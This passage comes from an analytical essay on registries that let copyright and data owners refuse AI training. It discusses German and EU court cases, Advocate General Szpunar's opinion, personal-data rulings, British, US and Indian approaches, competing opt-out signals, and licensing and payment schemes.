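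Accuracy is the bigger problem. A model that misread 1% of the sites would get 331,000 wrong. It would also have to find the right page and determine whether a 2015 ban on "automated access" covers training, and whether a platform's terms apply to its users' pictures. If courts start to accept opt-outs written in prose, careful developers may exclude any site whose terms are unclear. A newspaper that wants certainty should still use a standard signal, and a registry could help by offering a fixed set of choices instead of a text box.

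A default such as Shoptet's `ai-train=no` easily passes the Hamburg test, because software can read and act on it. It may still not be a valid reservation, since the directive requires the rightsholder to reserve the use expressly, and many shopkeepers have never seen the line. The platform might solve this by having shopkeepers authorise the reservation in its contract. The lower court in Hamburg was at least willing to consider a refusal in a stock site's terms, even though Kneschke hadn't written them himself. Until a higher court decides the point, a developer that ignores vendor defaults risks a lawsuit to gain only some shop pages.

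Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026, as dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) reported that morning. The court will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). It could confirm the requirement of automatic action, relax it, or decide the case on research grounds alone and leave the question open.

### Case C-250/25

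The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) could settle the matter for all member states, but it hasn't yet decided its first case on generative AI, in which Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) expected the case to determine what counts as an "appropriate" reservation.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He wants the court to reject the two questions about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained on the articles, according to the CJEU's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026). He also considers that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, the only use the publishers' special right covers. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Like Company hadn't claimed ordinary copyright in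 the articles.

Szpunar answered the training questions anyway, in case the judges disagree with him. He thinks the exception for text and data mining generally allows developers to train on protected works. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) describes his two limits on this. Developers need lawful access, so they can't use pirate libraries or get around technical barriers, and they must respect opt-outs. He accepts robots.txt as a normal way to opt out and names Google-Extended. Even a sentence in a site's terms might be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. This is consistent with the Hamburg court's approach of judging a refusal by the technology of its time.

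That would help site owners, but the photographer has no robots.txt file on the sailing forum. Accepting Google-Extended also seems generous to Google, because owners may then have to learn each company's own name for a refusal. Szpunar points to the training summaries under the AI Act as a way for owners to check whether developers obeyed their refusals. Those summaries would not help the photographer, whose site is too small to be listed.

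The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have only begun deliberating. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also calls some of his comments on the hypothetical questions "a provisional view only". If the judges follow his main advice, they won't rule on training at all, and national courts will keep deciding which refusals count until somebody brings a case with evidence of training.

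### Rulings on personal data

Different rules apply to the nurse's objection, and under them an opt-out can also help the developer. A company that relies on legitimate interest has to show that people's rights don't outweigh its purposes, which is easier if people could object beforehand. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It accepted Meta's legitimate interest, partly because users could object or make their posts private. The court ruled in urgent proceedings, without a full trial.

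Barczentewicz notes that Meta's unconditional opt-out follows a suggestion in the EDPB's opinion on AI models, although critics still don't think it lets people object effectively. A developer that scrapes the web could likewise use a central registry of objections as evidence that it gave people a real choice. It would probably want that evidence more than another list of copyright claims, since it can't rely on a text and data mining exception to process personal data.

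But the Cologne case concerned posts by account holders, whom Meta could notify and recognise. The newspaper's profile doesn't include the nurse's account name, and the nurse may never learn that a scraper has copied it. A court might give a registry little weight if most of the people concerned had never heard of it, or if the developer couldn't find them in its corpus.

### Britain, the United States and India

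Outside the EU, an opt-out registry often has no clear legal function, because the law treats owners who refuse the same as owners who say nothing.

| Legal system | If the owner says nothing | If the owner refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, general exception | Training is allowed | The developer needs permission |
| Britain, commercial training | The developer needs permission | The developer needs permission |
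| United States, if training is fair use | Training is allowed | Training is allowed |
| United States, if it isn't | The developer needs permission | The developer needs permission |
| India's proposal | Training is allowed, for a fee | Training is allowed, for a fee |

Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. The government had wanted to add a commercial exception with an opt-out, but in its March 2026 report on copyright and AI it no longer had a preferred option. The law hasn't changed, so a commercial developer that copies works in Britain needs a licence whether or not the owner has registered anything. Developers can avoid this by training elsewhere. Getty Images dropped its claim over Stable Diffusion's training during its London trial because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain.

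In the United States, the main question is whether training is fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on this in June 2025. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies wasn't. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but suggested that authors could often win by showing that a flood of generated books would hurt their sales. Neither ruling binds other courts. An owner's refusal generally doesn't change whether training is lawful, because fair use doesn't require permission and infringing training is unlawful even if the owner never objected. A registry entry might still help show that a developer knew about an objection, which can increase damages.

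Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in July 2025 that would require companies to get express consent before training on someone's copyrighted works or personal data, which would make a registry of permissions useful. Another bill, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their works. This would help owners check whether developers had ignored a registry of refusals.

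In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a statutory licence that would let developers train on any work they had accessed lawfully, with no right for owners to refuse. Once a developer earned money from its model, it would pay a share of its revenue to a central body, which would distribute the money to creators. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out. Under the committee's plan, developers wouldn't have to match refusals to a corpus, but a novelist who objects to training on principle would get a payment they didn't want. The plan would still require a registry so that the central body knew whom to pay.

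### Permission first

Many rightsholders object to opt-outs in principle. Copyright normally requires people to ask before they copy a work, but an opt-out requires the owner to act to prevent copying. That is a heavy burden for someone who doesn't know their work is being copied, and most of the artists Liu and colleagues surveyed had never heard of robots.txt. In Britain, 88% of those who answered the government's consultation through its online form wanted developers to be required to get a licence in every case, and only 3% supported the opt-out plan. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures may not reflect public opinion, but they show how little support the plan had among the people who cared most. Abu-Fadel reports that Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, makes the same objection to the shared training signal because he reads it as allowing training unless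 a publisher objects.

Developers reply that they can't ask everybody. Most owners of a web archive's pages would be hard to identify and wouldn't answer an email, so an opt-in rule would remove nearly all of their material, including that of people who wouldn't have minded. This is a good argument about how much material the rule would exclude, but it doesn't show that the owners agreed. Someone has to bear the burden, and a company with thousands of engineers can do so more easily than a photographer. Volunteer and university projects are the hardest cases because they also lack the resources to ask.

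Opt-in might also give individuals less control than it appears to. If developers needed permission, they would start with platforms that could grant it for millions of people at once. The sailing forum could put consent to training in its terms of service and sell the posts, and few members would read the change. The forum would then have opted in for its members, as Shoptet opted out for its shopkeepers. To prevent this, the law would have to require a separate, specific choice from each person, and many people would ignore that request as well.

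A registry of permissions would also need stricter checks on who is registering, because a false permission, like a false match, does more harm than a false refusal.

### One signal for everyone

Technology companies mostly want a single signal that works worldwide. Rijo quotes Google's promise that website owners will no longer be "managing separate instructions for every AI developer". A single signal would also help developers. Besides robots.txt, Open Future lists Cloudflare's signals, TDMRep, TDM·AI, C2PA, the picture industry's IPTC PLUS and Really Simple Licensing (RSL), and each has its own vocabulary. A developer who finds "AI input" refused in one protocol and "text and data mining" refused in another must guess how far the two overlap. LAION argued in its written submission to the Hamburg appeal court that software can't respect refusals reliably without shared terms.

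This warning about fragmentation is reasonable, and a registry with its own definitions would make matters worse. But the companies' solution is also the one that asks least of them. The shared signal covers a location and not a work, and it leaves out the use of pages in chatbots' answers. It isn't worldwide in practice either, since Meta hasn't committed to it. Springer also objected that the four companies had backed the draft before the IETF finished reviewing it, which he called "the antithesis" of the standards process. Open Future's worry is similar, that individual platforms will decide what a refusal means if public bodies take too long. (Its author, Paul Keller, edits the IETF's vocabulary and works on the CommonsDB registry, so he has a stake in the slower, open process.)

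Publishers also doubt that crawlers will read the signal. Abu-Fadel reports figures from ScalePost, a company that tracks AI traffic, on crawlers run by the four companies. Of roughly a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, 0.15% were for robots.txt. This low percentage doesn't show that the companies ignored the rules, because it still amounts to about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 per property per day, and a crawler may rely on a saved copy for a day.

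### Licences, and the data needed to pay people

Others would rather help copyright owners get paid than help them opt out. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for fair remuneration and easier voluntary licensing, and the Commission has promised to explore new measures as it reviews the copyright directive. RSL already lets a site's robots.txt point crawlers to a file that lists a price. This could work well for a large newspaper, but Open Future fears that it will create a new layer of intermediaries and make pay-per-crawl normal on the open web, which would hurt researchers and small developers most.

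A licence is worth little unless the owner can credibly refuse to grant it. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises Szpunar for assuming that publishers can bargain with Google, and says no competition authority has found that they can. A registry might help slightly, because a refusal that covers copies elsewhere is harder to get around. But a developer that can replace one newspaper with another doesn't need to pay either much, even if both refusals are effective.

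Collecting societies can bargain for many owners at once. Some countries allow extended collective licences, in which a representative society licenses works by people who aren't members. EU law permits these only if non-members can opt out, so such a scheme would also need a list of refusals. A society could use the same registry to exclude the opted-out works and to find the people it owes money.

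In an opinion on a Belgian law, in a separate case about online media, Szpunar accepted in principle that authors and performers could keep a right to payment, collected by societies, after selling their exclusive rights, but he objected to some of the law's detailed rules. The CJEU's *Press release No 168/26* (2026) adds that authors and performers must be able to allow uses for free, and that press publishers must be able to refuse uses. The case doesn't concern AI training, but if the court agrees and applies the same reasoning there, a licence that publishers couldn't refuse, like India's, would be difficult to introduce in the EU.

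A payment scheme needs all the data that a refusal needs, and much more. Suppose that the journalist and the magazine from 2015 both claim the same essay. If both refuse training, the developer can leave the essay out without knowing which of them owns it. If they are to be paid, somebody has to decide who owns it or how to split the money. The scheme also needs bank and tax details, a record of earlier owners, and some measure of how much each developer used. Developers would therefore have to disclose their corpora in far more detail than they do now, unless the scheme paid everyone by a formula that ignored actual use.

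Anthropic's settlement with book authors shows how hard it is to match works to their rights holders. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, over its pirated library. It had downloaded some seven million copies, but the settlement covered only about 482,000 works, because many copies were duplicates and a book needed a standard identifier and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office to qualify. Authors and publishers then had to file claims and agree on how to divide the money. Books are among the best documented works, and forum posts and holiday photographs have no comparable records.

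The sums would also be much smaller on the open web. If developers paid $1 billion a year for the 2.17 billion pages in Common Crawl's September archive, each page would earn about 46 cents, and the photographer's 40-page site would earn $18. Checking ownership and sending the money could use up much of that. Payment would also make false claims more attractive, because someone who registered a million copied pages would collect $460,000. A registry could start with refusals and let owners add payment details if a licensing scheme appears, but it would have to check those owners again before paying them.
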